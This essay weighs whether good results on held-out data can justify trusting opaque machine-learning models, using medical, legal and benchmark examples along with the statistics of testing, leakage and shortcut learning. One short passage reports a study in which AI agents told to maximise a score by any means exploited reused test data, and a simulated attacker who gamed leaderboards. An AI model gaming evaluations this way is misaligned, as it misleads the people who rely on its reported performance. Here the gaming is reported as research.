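- **Technical performance** includes accuracy and error rates, but also how people collected the data, how well the algorithm copes with a new domain, and whether similar methods have worked before. Therac-25, a machine for radiation therapy, lacked these indicators. Its makers had not tested its software thoroughly, and it gave patients overdoses.
- **Computer-based scientific practice** concerns whether the algorithm draws on established concepts, theories and expert knowledge.
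- **Social construction of reliability** is the work of other people who debate the outputs, test them and try to replicate them.

Durán's main positive example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and research papers. In 2020 its users identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The system had good search methods and used known relations between genes, diseases and drugs. Other researchers then warned that baricitinib could weaken the body's defences against viruses, which would be especially dangerous for patients with poor immunity. The team largely accepted this. Durán argues that the debate helped justify the output because it established which patients the suggestion applied to.

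He also stresses that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but only a fraction of its recommendations matched local doctors' judgement in South Korea and Denmark.

### The network that "recognised" criminals

Durán distinguishes reliability from accuracy. His example is a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang presented in 2016. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, of which some 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted for crimes. The network sorted the faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal", and Durán reports that it succeeded about 95% of the time.

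The figure of 0.954 is an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the network scores a random face from the criminal group higher than a random face from the other group. Guessing would give 0.5. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%. This suggests that the original score reflected some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

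Durán denies that anyone is justified in believing that a person is a criminal because this network classifies them as one. What counts as a crime depends on laws, and who commits one depends partly on social and economic conditions. The network performed well technically, but its two categories had no connection to established knowledge about any of this. He calls such work "just a bunch of data analysis".

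A defender of outcome validation can reply that Wu and Zhang did not test the outcomes well enough. They used one collection of photographs, and a network can rely on any difference in how people gathered the photographs of criminals and non-criminals. The 95% figure is also misleading, because even a network that classified 95% of each group correctly could be wrong about most of the people it flagged. Among 10,000 people of whom 100 were criminals, it would flag 95 of the criminals and 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 people. Only 95 of the 590 flagged people, or 16%, would be criminals.

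But Durán says that the belief would be unjustified no matter how accurate the network was. This is hard to reconcile with his definition of a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true most of the time. By that definition, a face classifier that was right everywhere should count as reliable. Whether it does depends on what the indicators are for.

The indicators in computational reliabilism could be evidence about how an algorithm will do on new cases. For example, a link between faces and convictions that fits nothing else people know about crime is more likely to be an accident of the photographs, so its lack of scientific grounding is a reason to expect the algorithm to fail. On this reading, computational reliabilism is a careful form of outcome validation. Alternatively, the indicators could be requirements in their own right. Users then wouldn't be justified in believing an algorithm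 that didn't meet them, even if it were right every time, which is hard to reconcile with judging by results.

The first reading better explains an exception that Durán allows. He imagines a version of BenevolentAI that only analyses data and has no medical knowledge built in. He says researchers shouldn't believe its suggestion at face value, but could come to believe it after clinical trials and after other scientists had compared it with what they know about the disease.

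### When people can check each answer

Once people have tested an algorithm's suggestion for themselves, it no longer matters much how the algorithm came up with it. Duede bases his defence of opaque models in science on this point. He uses an old distinction between the context of discovery, where scientists look for ideas worth pursuing, and the context of justification, where they show that a claim is true. He argues that opacity does no harm as long as the model is used only for discovery.

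Mathematicians trained a network to predict a knot's signature, then identified the three geometric quantities that mattered most to its predictions. They guessed a formula, constructed knots that violated it, corrected it, and proved the corrected version without reference to the network.

Duede's other example is predicting where aftershocks will occur. The best existing theory had an AUC of 0.583, barely better than guessing, while a network reached 0.85. Researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found that three, which geophysicists had not considered relevant, explained nearly all the variation in the forecasts. They could then defend an improved theory on the usual scientific grounds, without knowing whether the network represented any of those quantities internally.

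However, Duede only partly supports the Validation View. He thinks success on held-out data usually falls short of what a discipline requires when the model's output is the finding or the basis of a high-stakes decision. In his examples, the justification comes from an independent check.

The best checks on a model's results are in mathematics. Duede and Davey describe a language model that wrote programs to construct large "cap sets". A point in eight dimensions is a list of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and no three different points in a cap set may add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The largest previously known set had 496 points, and one of the model's programs produced a set with 512. This is easy to verify because any two points determine the only third point that could break the rule. A computer just has to check, for each of the 130,816 pairs, that the third point is not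 in the set.

A program called a proof checker can verify a model's proof even when the proof is too long for anyone to read. The model has to write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which each step applies an explicit rule. The checker confirms that the proof starts from accepted axioms and that every step follows the rules. Duede and Davey argue that a checked proof gives people mathematical knowledge even if the model is completely opaque, because they understand what the checker does.

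In 2026, AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of results that mathematicians had been unable to prove. The checker needs no information about the model that wrote a proof, and the model doesn't have to be reliable. It could write 999 bad proofs for every good one, and the checker would reject the bad ones.

Checking each answer gives a much stronger guarantee than a good test score. The four colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Duede and Davey describe the 1977 proof as reducing the theorem to 1,834 cases, which a computer then worked through. They imagine that a network that has never made a mistake on such problems approves every case. That would be strong evidence for the theorem, but not a proof. Even if the network erred only once in 10,000 cases, and its errors were independent, there would be a 17%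 chance of at least one error among the 1,834. If the network instead produced a colouring for each case, a simple program could check every colouring.

A proof checker can give a wrong result if it contains a bug or the computer malfunctions. A more common worry is that the formal statement may not match what its author meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) gives 0 whenever the ordinary answer would be negative, so the checker will accept a proof that 3 − 5 = 0. The proof is correct under Lean's definition, but someone who had ordinary subtraction in mind would have proved the wrong thing. A person therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, but doesn't have to read the proof.

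Few outputs outside mathematics and programming are this easy to check. An ophthalmologist could regrade every photograph that the retina network clears, but then the clinic would have little need for the network. The clinic's staff have to rely on the network's success rate instead, and most objections to the Validation View concern cases like this.

### What a patient needs to know

Bjerring and Busch imagine a network that uses hundreds of variables to predict an aggressive type of breast cancer better than any expert. It estimates that a patient called Mary has a 92% risk. Her doctor can tell her the number and that the network is very accurate, but he can't tell her why her risk is so high. In a second version, the network ranks treatments and places removing both breasts well above the hormonal treatment Mary would prefer. The doctor can discuss the side effects of each but can't explain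 the ranking.

Bjerring and Busch think this conflicts with the ideal of shared decision making, in which doctor and patient exchange information and deliberate together. Holm agrees, but he accepts that validation alone may justify a doctor in relying on a model for some decisions. He thinks an explanation is also needed when doctor and patient ought to decide together.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of 34 publications, found no consensus on whether clinical AI has to be explainable and mostly argued against requiring it. It points out that doctors already treat idiopathic conditions, which have no known cause, and that nobody thinks this makes informed consent impossible. It also argues that a doctor with other knowledge about the treatments can use it to give the patient reasons, with or without an explanation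 from the model, while a doctor without such knowledge could not judge whether the model's explanation was any good.

Pierce and colleagues take the middle position that accuracy is enough to justify treating today's patient, as long as research into causes continues for the sake of future patients. In *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, Gerdes argues that rigorous validation, together with other measures, can provide the kind of explainability that patients and doctors need to make autonomous decisions.

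Much of what Mary needs to know concerns consequences, such as how many patients like her survive under each treatment and what their lives are like afterwards. She can get this from good testing but not from a bare ranking. But the reasons for a ranking could also change her decision. Suppose the network ranks the hormonal treatment low because many patients in its data stopped taking the tablets. Mary could not learn this from an overall success rate. If she knew it, she could say that she would keep taking them, and the ranking might no longer apply to her.

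The objection is therefore strong for treatment advice but weaker for screening, where a positive result only sends the patient to a specialist who can examine her. Holm adds that no prediction, however accurate, is enough to decide what Mary should do, because the decision also depends on her values. An explanation of the network would not be enough either, for the same reason.

### Accuracy and what doctors do with it

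Hatherley and colleagues object that a more accurate model may not lead to better care, because doctors have to interpret its output and decide whether to act on it. Experts in particular tend to reject algorithms after seeing them make even small mistakes, and more so when the algorithm seems opaque. A less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore do more good.

A simple calculation shows how. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time on their own. An opaque model is right 95% of the time, but they follow it in only 60% of cases, chosen without regard to whether it is right. An interpretable model is right 92% of the time, and they follow it in 90% of cases. The proportions of correct decisions are:

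- **Opaque model:** 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 80% = 89.0%
- **Interpretable model:** 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.8%

With these made-up numbers, the less accurate model wins. If the doctors followed both models equally often, it would lose.

Hatherley and colleagues also report the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's view that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is largely a myth, especially for data with meaningful variables, such as medical records. The 2025 review replies that explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms, so the best explainable one can't outperform the best one overall. This is true, but it doesn't establish the size of any gap, which may be zero. It also doesn't follow that developers who ignore explainability will find the best algorithm.

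The point about doctors' behaviour is an objection to measuring the wrong outcome. Nobody can tell in advance which of the two models would help patients more, so we have to compare the results of doctors who use them. Ghassemi and colleagues already cover this by demanding evidence of better health. Hatherley and colleagues have a good case against choosing models by accuracy alone, but the Validation View does not require that.

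### Keeping control

Cinà and colleagues accept that models need rigorous testing but argue that testing alone cannot prevent a loss of human control. AI can spread quickly through a health system, and it may be biased against some groups, rely on spurious correlations, or become unreliable when its inputs change. They also fear that clinicians who cannot engage with a model's reasoning will become "mere executors" of its instructions.

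Testers can look for several of these dangers without examining the model's internal features. They can measure performance separately for each group of patients and keep measuring it after the model goes into use. But a doctor cannot tell from a success rate which outputs are wrong. If a model is right 95% of the time, she knows that about one patient in twenty will get a wrong answer, but not whether it is the patient in front of her. Cinà and colleagues suggest that an explanation of the prediction could help. If the prediction rests mainly on a patient's weight and blood glucose, the doctor can consider whether that makes sense for this patient.

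Explanations help only if doctors can use them to tell good outputs from bad ones, and post-hoc explanations can be wrong. The 2025 review cites findings that clinicians struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones, which can mislead them. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, however, argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI more accurate together. Researchers can find out whether a given model's explanations help by comparing doctors who see them with doctors who see only the outputs.

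Cinà and colleagues also say that developers discard the vast majority of models before clinical testing because explanation techniques show them to be medically implausible. They give no figures, but trials are slow and expensive, so a cheap way to weed out bad candidates would be valuable. Someone who holds the Validation View can accept this use of explanations, since the view only covers when doctors may use a finished model.

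## What does a good score on held-out data prove?

A clinic's staff rely on a success rate measured in a test. Under certain conditions, that rate is mathematically guaranteed to be close to the rate on future patients, whatever features the model uses. Those conditions often don't hold in practice.

### The guarantee

The simplest loss is 1 when the model's answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. With this loss, the risk R(f) is the probability that the model f gets a new case from the distribution P wrong. The test error is the fraction of n test cases that it gets wrong:

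R̂(f) = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The guarantee requires that the test cases come from the same distribution as future cases, that they are independent of each other, and that the developers settled on f without using them.

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a textbook, gives the proof, which is short. The first test case is a random case from P that had no influence on the choice of f, so the expected loss on it is R(f) by definition. The same is true of every other test case. The expected total is therefore n × R(f), and dividing by n gives

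E[R̂(f)] = R(f)

On average, then, the test error is neither too high nor too low. The proof uses no information about how f works, so it holds whether the model counts haemorrhages, adds up sines and cosines, or responds to a texture that no person can see. This result is the strongest mathematical support for the Validation View.

This step does not require the cases to be independent, though independence affects how far a single test result is likely to be from R(f).

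### How far off one test can be

If the cases are independent, each one is like the flip of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability R. The typical distance between the test error and the risk, called the standard error, is √(R(1−R)/n). Suppose a model makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases. The test error is 5%, and the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or about 0.22 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it is 5% plus or minus 0.43 points. If people repeated the test many times with fresh cases, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true risk.

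That calculation relies on an approximation, the bell curve. Hoeffding's inequality avoids it. For any loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the margin on the right-hand side is 1.36 percentage points. It is wider because the inequality has to hold for every possible error rate, including those near 50%, where results vary most. The inequality does not include the number of weights, so the margin is the same for a formula with five weights as for a network with 22 million.

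In these formulas, n is the number of cases used to calculate the figure, which can be much smaller than the total number tested. Google's retina network had a sensitivity of 97.5% on a test of nearly 10,000 photographs, but sensitivity is calculated only from the photographs that show referable disease. There were fewer than 800 of those, so the margin of error is more than one percentage point either way.

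### Failures too rare to see

If a model makes no errors, the first formula gives a margin of zero, which is clearly wrong. A better approach is to find the highest failure rate at which a flawless run would still be plausible. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 cases, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 3,000 flawless cases, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1% at the usual 95% confidence level.

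If a model handles n cases without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show that a model fails less than once in a million cases, testers need about 3 million cases without a failure. If one failure turns up, they need about 4.7 million in total. Testers must start again from zero for a new version of the model, because the guarantee applies only to one fixed f. Testing can therefore establish an ordinary error rate with fairly few cases, but it takes a very large number to show that something almost never happens.

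### Choosing the winner on the test

Developers often break the requirement to settle on a model before testing it. Seldin compares the problem to choosing an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. If there are enough poor archers, one will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen. Similarly, if 1,000 models answer yes-or-no questions by guessing, the best will get about 51.6% right on a test with 10,000 questions and about 66% on a test with 100.

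If the developers fix all the candidates in advance, the correction is simple. The chance that the test misleads them about at least one of M models is no more than the sum of the chances for each model. To keep the total at δ, they allow each model only δ/M, and the margin becomes

√(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

For the best of 1,000 models tested on 10,000 cases, this margin is 2.30 points, compared with 1.36 for a single model. Choosing from a million models would raise it only to 2.96, because the number of models, M, appears inside a logarithm.

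Correcting for repeated testing is harder when developers look at a score before deciding what to build next. They have no fixed list of candidates, because a different score could have led them to a different model. Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that Hoeffding's inequality then no longer applies directly, even if the test cases stay secret. Textbooks advise using a test set once, but machine learning researchers have spent years competing on the same public test sets, or benchmarks.

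By 2019 researchers had used the ImageNet photographs in this way for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked the results by building a new test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers similar instructions for deciding whether a photograph showed a given object. They matched the new photographs to the old ones by how many workers recognised the object, then ran dozens of older and newer models on both sets.

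All the models did worse on the new photographs, by 11 to 14 points. The model with the best original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. This looks like the damage that statisticians had warned about, but if reuse had caused it, the newest models should have lost the most, since their developers had had the most time to adapt to the old photographs. In fact they lost slightly less. The results fit a straight line:

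new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A model that scored 75% on the old test would score about 63% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would score about 69%. The order of the models hardly changed, so improvements on the old test had carried over to the new one. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that reuse of the old test had lowered every model's new score by a similar amount, but they thought the main cause was that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they used only the photographs that workers had recognised most often, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test.

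*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the drop to the matching. A small group of workers gives only a rough measure of how recognisable a photograph is, so matching on that measure let in harder photographs than intended. Correcting for this bias left 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes this as the usual pattern, in which model rankings carry over from one dataset to another but accuracy figures do not. That is reassuring for a researcher comparing two methods, but less so for a clinic, which needs the accuracy figure itself to decide whether a model is good enough. Here, a careful attempt to repeat the same sampling procedure changed accuracy by more than ten points.

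### When reuse does harm

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) later measured the effect of reuse directly by training 36,000 models for *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. For each type of network, they tried 30 combinations of settings at a time and compared choosing the best one on the test set with choosing it on separate data. Choosing on the test set raised the average score by only 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, but by up to 2.81 points on a text task with fewer than 3,000 examples. On each of the five benchmarks, both methods ranked the same type of network first. The team chose the settings at random, though, and a developer who uses each result to choose the next settings could inflate the score more.

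Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, offer an explanation for why the harm is often small. A successful method can usually be described by a few familiar choices, such as a type of network and a training schedule. In their experiments, an AI agent developed a model using scores on reused data. Another agent then summarised the method in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a third rebuilt the model from only the summary and the training data. The rebuilt models largely matched the originals. A summary that short can carry very little information about individual test cases. The number of possible summaries is also limited, so the formula for M models applies again, with M as that number.

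The explanation does not cover developers who set out to exploit the test. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the reused data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the score was more than 10% better than on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Allouah and Duchi simulated an attacker who submitted thousands of variants to language model benchmarks. The attacker's final entry falsely appeared to be the best in 95% of trials when the leaderboard revealed results on several separate tasks, and in 49% when it revealed only new records in one overall score. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same problem.

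Outsiders often can't correct the score because they don't know how many models the developer tried. According to *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026), before one release Meta tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 language model on a platform where models compete in head-to-head comparisons. It then released the best one. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), testing 10 variants privately raised the best score on such a platform by about 100 points.

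### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model gets information in training or testing that reveals the answers but that it will not have in use. For example, a developer might leave copies of some test cases in the training data. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues cite a finding that 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a popular collection of small pictures, had duplicates in the training set. Removing the duplicates lowered models' performance by up to 14% in relative terms.

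Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, their list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. One review on the list found such problems in 48 of 71 papers in clinical epidemiology, and another found them in 156 of 171 papers on predicting court decisions. These figures do not give the rate for science as a whole, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. But the list probably misses many cases, because some errors cannot be found without a paper's code and data. This was true of the errors in well-known papers reporting that complex models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, an old statistical method. When Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined these papers and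 corrected the leakage, the advantage essentially disappeared.

Leakage can occur even when the data are split correctly, and court decisions are an example. Researchers would like to predict a ruling from what the parties know beforehand, but they usually have only the published judgment, which a judge wrote after deciding the case. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) studied 33,158 claims from British employment tribunals, using short summaries of the facts. They had a language model check the 5,000 three-word phrases that their main model used, and it picked out 200 that might reveal the outcome, such as "claimant failed to".

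The main model scored 62.3 out of 100. A model that used only the 200 suspect phrases scored 56.1, while legal experts who had read the same summaries scored about 51. But when the team removed those phrases and retrained the model, it scored 61.6. So the phrases alone were enough for a fairly good score, but the model did almost as well without them. The list is only a rough guide to leakage, since a law professor agreed with the language model on just 53% of a sample. One phrase on the list, "unauthorised deduction from", looks more like the name of a type of claim than a clue to the result.

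Leakage is a serious problem for outcome validation because it cannot be detected from the score. The best protection is to record predictions before the outcomes exist, and so before they can leak, as weather forecasters do every day.

### Several cases from one patient

The margins above assume that each test case provides fresh information. Medical datasets often contain several images of the same patient, and a model that misreads one of them is more likely to misread the others. If there are m images per patient and ρ is the correlation between the model's errors on two images of the same patient, the variance of the test error grows by a factor of

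1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose the 10,000 cases with 500 errors are four photographs each of 2,500 patients. If the model always gets a patient's four photographs all right or all wrong, then ρ = 1 and the test is only as informative as one with 2,500 independent cases. The margin of error doubles from 0.43 to 0.85 points. With ρ = 0.5, the margin is 0.68 points. The estimated error rate is still correct on average, but treating the photographs as independent makes the margin too narrow. Testers can avoid this by counting patients instead of photographs.

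It is worse if photographs of one patient end up on both sides of the split. The model may learn to recognise the patient's eye and recall the grade, which will not help it grade new patients. This is another form of leakage, and it makes the score itself too high. Splitting the data by patient prevents this. For the same reason, Watson and colleagues kept all the claims from each tribunal case on the same side.

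### What an average hides

Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the average over all cases. The 500 errors in 10,000 cases could be spread very unevenly. Suppose 200 of the cases come from a particular group of patients, and the model is right about only 60% of them. That group accounts for 80 errors, and the other 420 are spread over 9,800 cases, so the model is 95.7% accurate for everyone else. Bringing the small group up to the same accuracy would raise the overall score of 95% by less than one point.

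Testers can report results for each group separately, but the margins of error are much wider. With 200 cases, the margin on the 60% figure is 6.8 points either way. Reducing it to one point would take about 9,200 cases from the group, and a random sample would need about 460,000 cases to include that many. Testers can instead seek out extra cases from the group, which is much cheaper.

Testers also have to know which groups to compare. They can compare a model's results for men and women, or for different cameras, because they already know these categories. If the model relies on features that do not match human concepts, its errors may be concentrated among patients who share a property nobody has thought of. The overall average includes those errors, but nobody would know to score those patients separately.

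An average can also hide differences between types of error. Seldin gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3 million Danish kroner, where calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000. Suppose two alarms are each wrong 10 times in 10,000 cases, but the first makes only false alarms and the second only misses fires. The first alarm's errors cost 20,000 kroner in total, and the second's cost 30 million. A tester can account for this difference by choosing a loss that reflects the costs, and the proof above works for that loss too.

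### Calibration

Many models give a probability with each answer. If the probabilities are accurate, they can help a doctor judge which answers to doubt. A model is calibrated if a fraction p of the cases to which it gives probability p turn out positive. If it gives each of 100 patients a 20% chance of disease, about 20 of them should have it.

Testers check this by grouping cases with similar predictions and counting. The table shows invented results for 10,000 patients:

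| Predicted probability of disease | Patients | Expected number with disease | Actual number with disease | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,000 | 300 | 310 | 5.2% |
| 20% | 2,500 | 500 | 490 | 19.6% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 350 | 35.0% |
| 90% | 500 | 450 | 300 | 60.0% |

A doctor could rely on this model's low probabilities, but its high ones are much too high. Developers can often correct this without changing the features. Here they could have the program display 60% wherever the model gives 90%, and check the corrected figures on new cases.

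Good calibration does not make a model useful. In this example 1,450 of the 10,000 patients have the disease, so a program that gave everyone a probability of 14.5% would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell any two patients apart. Calibration is also an average, so the patients with a prediction of 20% could be an equal mixture of a group with a true rate of 10% and a group with a true rate of 30%. Calibration holds only for the distribution in the test, so the probabilities may all be too high at a clinic where the disease is rarer.

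### What the label records

All these calculations treat the recorded labels as correct. If 3% of them are wrong, a model that always answers correctly will score 97%, while a model that reproduces the labellers' mistakes will score 100%. A larger test does not help, because it only measures agreement with faulty labels more precisely.

A label can also be recorded correctly but measure the wrong thing. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial program that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The program was meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but need is hard to measure, so the developers had it predict how much each patient's care would cost.

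Cost is a reasonable stand-in for need if equally sick people receive equal care. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The program therefore gave them lower scores than their health warranted. It automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of scores for extra care. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

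An ordinary held-out test would not have revealed this problem, and neither would a check of calibration by race, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs. Obermeyer and colleagues found it without studying how the program worked inside, by comparing the scores with another outcome, the patients' actual illnesses. When they worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost instead, the excess illness among Black patients with the same score as White patients fell by 84%.

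## How can a model score well for reasons that will not hold?

The program that predicted health costs went wrong because its labels measured the wrong thing. But a model can also fail in use when its labels are correct and its test has no leakage. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish two causes. Sometimes a misleading feature in the data improves the score, so training for the best score will produce a model that uses it. At other times, good and bad models score equally well on the available data, and arbitrary choices during training determine which one the developers get.

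Training the model again can help to tell these two cases apart. If a misleading feature improves the score, every model trained on the data should fail in much the same way. If the data do not determine which features a model uses, models that differ only in arbitrary details of training will fail in different ways, and some may not fail at all.

### Ink marks on skin

Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a lesion they think is cancerous. D'Amour and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Winkler and colleagues, who found that a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on these ink marks.

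In an invented example, a hospital tests two models on 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, half of them cancers. Its doctors have marked 95% of the cancers and 5% of the harmless lesions in ink. The first model reports cancer whenever it detects ink, so it correctly classifies 4,750 of the 5,000 cancers and 4,750 of the 5,000 harmless lesions, or 95% overall. The second model uses only the lesion itself and is right 88% of the time.

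A hospital then uses both models on photographs that a nurse takes before a doctor has looked at the lesions. None of the photographs has ink, so the ink model classifies every lesion as harmless. If half the lesions are cancers, it is right 50% of the time and misses every cancer. The lesion model is still right 88% of the time.

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, define the difference between the two kinds of feature. They divide a model's input into a core part c and a spurious part s. With y as the correct answer, and P(y | c) as its probability given c, their definition amounts to two conditions:

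in training: P(y | c, s) ≠ P(y | c)

in use: P(y | c, s) = P(y | c)

In the training data, the ink provides information about the diagnosis that the lesion's appearance does not. D'Amour and colleagues point out that the doctor who drew the mark may have known things that the photograph does not show. Even a model that judged lesions perfectly well from their appearance could therefore raise its score by also using the ink. At the second hospital, the ink adds no information about the diagnosis. A model that relies on such a spurious signal has learned a shortcut.

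A random split cannot reveal this. If the developers set aside 2,000 of the 10,000 photographs at random, about 95% of the cancers among them will have ink, just as in the training set, and the ink model will score about 95%. A developer who used this test to choose between the two models would pick the one that fails. The mathematical guarantee for held-out tests still holds, but it covers only further photographs from the first hospital, with the doctors' marks on them.

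A shortcut can be something people have a word for, such as an ink mark, so shortcuts are a separate problem from features that people cannot name, although people can more easily suspect a shortcut they can name. Researchers define shortcuts in several ways. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three common definitions: a feature that fails when the distribution shifts, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes can disrupt. By the last definition, the invisible image patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied would be shortcuts even if they always predicted correctly. The first definition is the relevant one for judging a model by its results.

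Li, Gai and Zhang also studied when networks pick up shortcuts. They trained a network to separate handwritten digits below five from the rest, using pictures in which the digit's colour was a shortcut to the answer. The network learned the colour quickly, and shape became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the pictures made the network depend more on colour, while updating the weights after smaller batches made it depend less on colour.

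### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known medical case comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues described it in 2015. One program learned readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. That was true in the data, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Because of this danger, the hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

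A neural network was the most accurate model in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers decided not to use it on patients because they assumed it had learned the same pattern about asthma and worried that it had learned others nobody had noticed.

Suppose that 10% of ordinary patients die, and that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care but 20% would die without it. A model trained on the records predicts a 5% risk of death for an asthmatic patient and recommends treating her at home, where her risk is 20%.

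The records correctly showed which patients died, so better labels would not have helped. A held-out test would have confirmed the pattern, as would external validation at any other hospital that gave asthmatic patients intensive care. The prediction becomes false only when doctors act on it, because a patient sent home does not get the intensive care that made it true. Testing predictions alone cannot find this error. A trial that measured patient outcomes when doctors used the model could find it, but some patients might die first. The researchers instead found it because one of their programs produced rules they could read.

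### Giveaway phrases and long articles

A shortcut can be available to a model without the model depending on it much. In the study of employment tribunal claims by Watson and colleagues, a model that used only 200 suspect phrases did nearly as well as the main model. But when the team removed those phrases from the test cases without changing the main model, its score fell only from 62.3 to 60.9.

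The legal experts who read the summaries also marked 289 of the 1,128 test claims as containing language that gave away the result. All but one of the standard classifiers did better on those claims than on the others. The exception used only single words, so it could not recognise a phrase such as "judgment for claimant". So the main model apparently used giveaway phrases, perhaps including some that were not on the list.

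Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, found a much larger effect in XLM-RoBERTa, a model already trained on text in 100 languages, after it was trained further to tell real news from fake news in Urdu. In Haroon's training collection, the fake articles averaged 117 words and the real ones only 35, because real breaking news tends to come as short agency reports. Accuracy in the held-out test was 92.9%. On a second collection, in which both real and fake articles averaged 160 to 170 words, accuracy was 50.1%, and the model labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles as fake.

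According to Haroon, the model had learned to treat long articles as fake. This explanation fits the result. It also fits the finding that a model trained on the second collection, where length was no help, classified 77.3% of the first correctly. But when Haroon cut every article in the first collection to 50 words and retrained the model, its accuracy there fell only to 92.2%. Length was therefore not essential for a high score, although the cut did not fully remove the clue, because many real articles were already shorter than 50 words. Haroon did not test the retrained model on the second collection, which would have been more informative. The collections also differed in subject, with politics prominent in one and cricket and films in the other, so length may be only part of the explanation.

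An English collection in the same study had a different flaw. All its real articles came from the news agency Reuters, and its fake ones came from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. The network scored 100% on the held-out test, but so did two simple methods based on word frequencies. On another English collection, the network's accuracy was 50.1%. When a simple method gets a perfect score on a task that people find hard, the data probably contain an easy clue.

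### Relying on a shortcut without failing

A shortcut does harm only if it stops working. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) works this out for a case with two yes-or-no clues to a yes-or-no answer. The core clue is equally reliable everywhere, while the shortcut's reliability varies. In Li's simulated example, the core clue is right 77.5% of the time, and the shortcut is right 90% of the time in the training data.

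Li proves that logistic regression with a penalty on large weights will follow the shortcut whenever the shortcut is more reliable than the core clue in training. What happens next depends on where people use the model:

| Place of use | Shortcut is right | Error rate if the model follows the shortcut | Error rate if it follows the core clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 90% | 10% | 22.5% |
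| Shortcut slightly weaker | 85% | 15% | 22.5% |
| Shortcut mostly reversed | 35% | 65% | 22.5% |

Where the shortcut is only slightly weaker, users are still better off with the model that relies on it. The two rules are equally accurate where the shortcut is right 77.5% of the time, and below 50% the shortcut is worse than guessing.

More training data of the same kind would not help. If training simply picks whichever clue makes fewer mistakes on n examples, the probability that it picks the shortcut is at least

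1 − exp(−n × 0.25² / 8)

which is above 99% for 600 examples. The 0.25 is the difference between the two clues' correlations with the answer, 0.80 and 0.55.

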